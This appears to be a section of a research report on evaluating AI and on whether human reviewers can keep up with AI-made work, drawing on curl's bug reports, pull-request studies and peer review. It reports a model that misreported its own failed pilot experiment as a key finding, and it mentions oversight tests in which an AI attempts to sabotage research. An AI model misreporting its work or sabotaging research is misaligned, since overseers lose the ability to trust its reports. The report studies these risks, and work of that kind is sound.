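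Model judges may also miss serious faults in professional work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own office and holds the results to the standard it expects of its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met that standard. A model that doesn't notice when its own work falls short would be a poor judge of such work.

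*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra clearly misjudged its own work. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge prone to the same mistake would probably have accepted the report.

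There is good evidence on the other side. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic papers with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they used. An AI judge usually chose the AI reviews, and so did people who had edited journals, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. The AI judge's choices alone would prove little, given the known bias. The editors didn't know which reviews came from AI, so their choices are much stronger evidence.

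Switching to model judges doesn't solve the problem of contaminated human data, because evaluators still need people like these editors to find out when a judge is right. Suppose a judge agrees with unaided people 70% of the time and with chatbot answers 95% of the time. If 30% of the "human" ratings come from chatbots, the judge's measured agreement with humans is 77.5%, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

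### What reliable human data costs

Watching people work gives the best assurance that their answers are their own. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud and a researcher records the answers, but they warn that this takes far more staff time and that recording raises privacy concerns. The survey by Zhang and colleagues took each person about eight minutes, so supervising 211 people one at a time would take about 29 hours. Supervising the same number through a two-hour benchmark would take more than 400 hours.

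Known experts are expensive too. Hiring 50 programmers for eight hours each would cost $20,000 at METR's lower rate of $50 an hour and $60,000 at its earlier rate of $150. Evaluators can also know who an expert is without knowing how they did the work, as with Anthropic's analysts. Experts who work from home still need a clear rule about using AI, and evaluators need a way to check that they follow it.

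Archived answers collected before ChatGPT's release cost almost nothing to reuse. Veselovsky and colleagues could train such a specific detector because they had 128 human summaries from the original version of their task. But archives contain answers only to old questions, which may be in later models' training data. Archived answers are therefore more useful for checking newer human data than for testing current models.

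Blocking copy and paste and asking people not to use AI both reduce AI use but don't end it. In a test by Prolific's staff, the company's own checker caught all 125 surveys that AI completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The AI surveys in that test were done entirely by AI, whereas many of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved a single question to ChatGPT.

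About half of the assisted submissions included multiple-choice, rating or other fixed-format answers. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended responses, so it would be of little use for a multiple-choice benchmark.

Since a few workers account for most of the AI use, platforms could instead track each worker's record across many studies. Leaving out the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate of AI use from 1% to 0.4%. Payment decisions don't help identify these workers, though, because researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly banned AI and a decision was on record.

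Evaluators can at least publish how they got their human baseline, which takes little work compared with collecting it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they could use. A report without a human baseline should explain why. Such a standard would let readers see whether the evaluators had allowed AI, forbidden it or never mentioned it, though it can't stop a participant from secretly using a chatbot.

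## Can people still review the volume of AI-made work?

Some of the busiest software projects no longer have enough reviewers to check all the AI-assisted work they receive, even when most of it is good. A model can write a bug report or a code change in minutes, but a person may need hours to check it. The best measurements come from open-source software, where reviewers leave a public record. Scientific peer review and the checking of AI systems are under similar strain.

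### The cost of each valid report

Suppose a security team spends two hours on every bug report. If it receives 100 reports and 15 are valid, it spends 200 hours, or 13.3 hours per valid report. AI then makes reports easier to write, and the team receives 400, of which 20 are valid. Reading them all takes 800 hours, or 40 hours per valid report. In general,

cost per valid report = time per report / share of reports that are valid

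Finding the five additional valid reports takes 600 more hours, or 120 hours each. If the team still has only 200 hours, it can read a quarter of the reports. It will find about five valid ones, compared with 15 before, even though more valid reports were submitted.

Valid reports usually take longer to handle than invalid ones, because somebody has to fix the fault and warn users. A large number of valid reports can overwhelm a team too.

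### The curl project's bug reports

Both kinds of flood have hit curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. The project paid rewards for reports of security faults from April 2019 until 31 January 2026 (*The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that AI-generated reports had cut the share of valid reports from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If reviewing each report took as long as before, finding a valid one took three to five times as much work.

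Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, had tried milder measures first, according to the software news site LWN. He asked people submitting reports to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them publicly helped somewhat.

The junk then largely disappeared. By April 2026, about 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, although nearly all of them now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have helped, but developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

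The workload kept growing anyway. In posts published alongside *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. He said he was spending almost all his working days on them. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to report less serious faults in public, where outsiders can help assess them.

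In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security faults, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. If each report took two hours to review, the maintainers would spend 18 hours per confirmed vulnerability, or 2.2 hours per fault if ordinary bugs are also counted. Whether the reports were worth reading depends on how much the project values fixing small bugs, many of which no user had run into.

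But in September, an Anthropic researcher using the same service had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A team that ignored AI-assisted reports would have missed this flaw, which under rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

### AI-written code changes

Outsiders usually contribute code through a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or close. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. It found 1,786 in 76 projects, two of which accounted for 42%. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours.

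These figures are minimums, since maintainers can close slop without marking it. Afroz and colleagues compared all 2025 pull requests in 294 widely used projects with a forecast based on the previous two years. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, and the share that maintainers merged was 1.1% lower.

The change was much larger for people who contributed to a project only once. Their merge rate was 18% below the forecast, so maintainers had to consider about 22% more of these pull requests for each one they merged. But one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Regular contributors sent nearly all the rest, and their merge rate fell by only 3.5%. Afroz and colleagues call this an ecosystem-wide crisis, which seems too strong for an average change of this size, though some projects have clearly been affected much more. The study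 didn't identify which pull requests involved AI, so other changes in 2025 may explain part of the result.

Studies that identify AI-written pull requests disagree about how they fare. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 45% of those from GitHub's Copilot. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using much the same data reach opposite conclusions about whether AI or human pull requests do better, depending on which agents and projects they include. Comparing work by the same people is fairer. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a study that did this and found that projects merged developers' Claude Code pull requests less often than their other ones.

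An accepted change hasn't necessarily had a careful review. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. Some developers probably checked their own agent's work before merging it, which would leave no record.

When people do review AI code, it seems to take a little more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The study counted rounds rather than hours, so the difference in working time could be larger or smaller.

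### AI as a reviewer

AI can also do some of the reviewing. In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Developers therefore read about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions made the code longer and more complex.

AI reviewers use some of the human attention they are meant to save. They can still be worth having if a bad suggestion takes seconds to dismiss and a good one prevents a serious fault. Stenberg says curl's merged code would be worse without its AI reviewers, which work alongside human ones. AI analysis tools also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in less than a year. This is good evidence that the tools find real faults, but it is not a controlled test of whether they make human reviewers more accurate.

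In a controlled test, the organisers of ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had an AI system comment on randomly chosen peer reviews, pointing out vague criticisms and possible misunderstandings. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and readers who didn't know which version was which usually preferred the revised one. The trial shows that AI can help reviewers write clearer reviews, but not that it helps them find more errors in papers.

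Many reviewers go further and let AI write the review. The company that makes the Pangram detectors estimated that 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, compared with about 1% of the submitted papers. Some of those reviewers may have read the paper and used a chatbot only to write up their opinion. AI reviews can also be good, as King and Worthington found, but an editor who receives one can't tell whether a person has checked the paper.

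Pressure on reviewers has also led to limits on what people may submit. In October 2025 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, stopped taking computer science survey articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) unless a journal or conference has already accepted them. This reduces the work for arXiv's volunteer moderators, but it leaves the checking to journals and conferences whose own reviewers may be using chatbots.

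### Checking the development of AI

AI developers also rely on people to review code, safety research and evaluation reports. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for pull requests with no sign of AI use and to 36% for those with signs of it.

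Multiplying the first two figures gives a rough estimate that total comments per contributor rose by about 30%. This suggests that reviewers are writing at least as much as before but spreading their comments over nearly three times as much code. The share of pull requests that got any human review stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use, but fell below 30% for accounts that submit pull requests in bulk.

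Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that the code has fewer problems. Bodkin and colleagues didn't measure how many faults reviewers missed, and they had no access to the leading companies' private code. The evidence from inside those companies is mostly testimony. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." It is reasonable to infer that human oversight there is declining, but nobody has published a measurement of how many more faults get through.

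The evidence on lost skill is also indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. This suggests that new reviewers may never acquire some skills, but it doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose them.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of a company's research and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help. If the team doesn't understand a share f of its work, the chance that n random audits will reveal at least one such case is

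1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work were not understood, 17 audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one such piece. If the share were 5%, it would take 90 audits. The proposal is untested, and it measures understanding rather than the ability to catch faults. A more direct test, credited to Chan and colleagues, is to have an AI system try to sabotage a research project and see whether the usual oversight detects it.

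### Reducing the load

A quick first check can save a lot of time if it is reasonably accurate. Suppose the security team with 400 reports spends five minutes on each, discarding 90% of the invalid ones and keeping 90% of the valid ones. It then has 56 reports to read in full, 18 of them valid. The check and the full reading together take about 145 hours, or 8 hours per valid report instead of 40, but the team discards two reports of real faults without reading them in full.

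Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt various measures. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Measure | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests before human review | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unread | 71% |
| Making contributors show that they understand their work | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
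| Using an AI reviewer as a first filter | 48% |
| Requiring verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement | 39% |

These answers show willingness, but not whether the measures work. Disclosure rules are easy to introduce but hard to enforce, as curl's maintainers discovered. Of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues identified, only 14% disclosed AI use at the start. Disclosure rules can also disadvantage honest contributors if reviewers are stricter with declared AI work.

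Automatic tests take none of a reviewer's time, so they are a sensible place to start. But they don't show whether a working change is worth having. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers cited a failed build for 42 pull requests but called 92 pointless and 76 duplicates. Projects can also make senders do more of the checking. The curl project asks people who report a fault for a program that triggers it, which is harder to fake than a fluent description.

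Software may be able to sort submissions as they arrive. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports an F1 score above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for predicting which pull requests maintainers will accept. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if maintainers accept 80% of pull requests, predicting "accept" every time scores 0.89. The paper's models were much worse at predicting how much work a review would take, which is what an overloaded maintainer most needs to know.

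*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes projects that instead approve contributors in advance or cap the number of pull requests per person, and warns that such rules may also hinder legitimate contributors. A cap would probably help less than one might expect, because the 1,786 slop pull requests came from 1,074 people. Even a limit of one per person across all the projects would have stopped only about 40% of them.

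Reputation rules are harder on newcomers, who have no record. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that the 239 practitioners they surveyed put more weight on how a newcomer takes part in the current review than on the newcomer's profile. That is probably fairer, but a maintainer has to start the review to see how the newcomer takes part.

Another option is a deposit that the sender loses if the report is invalid. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and the deposit is $20. Someone with a 1% chance of being right would lose $9.80 on average by sending the report, while someone with a 15% chance would gain $133. The deposit discourages careless reports without requiring anyone to detect AI, though it also shuts out people who can't afford the risk. It would be less suitable for a project like curl, which now pays no rewards, because volunteers would have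 to risk their own money to help.
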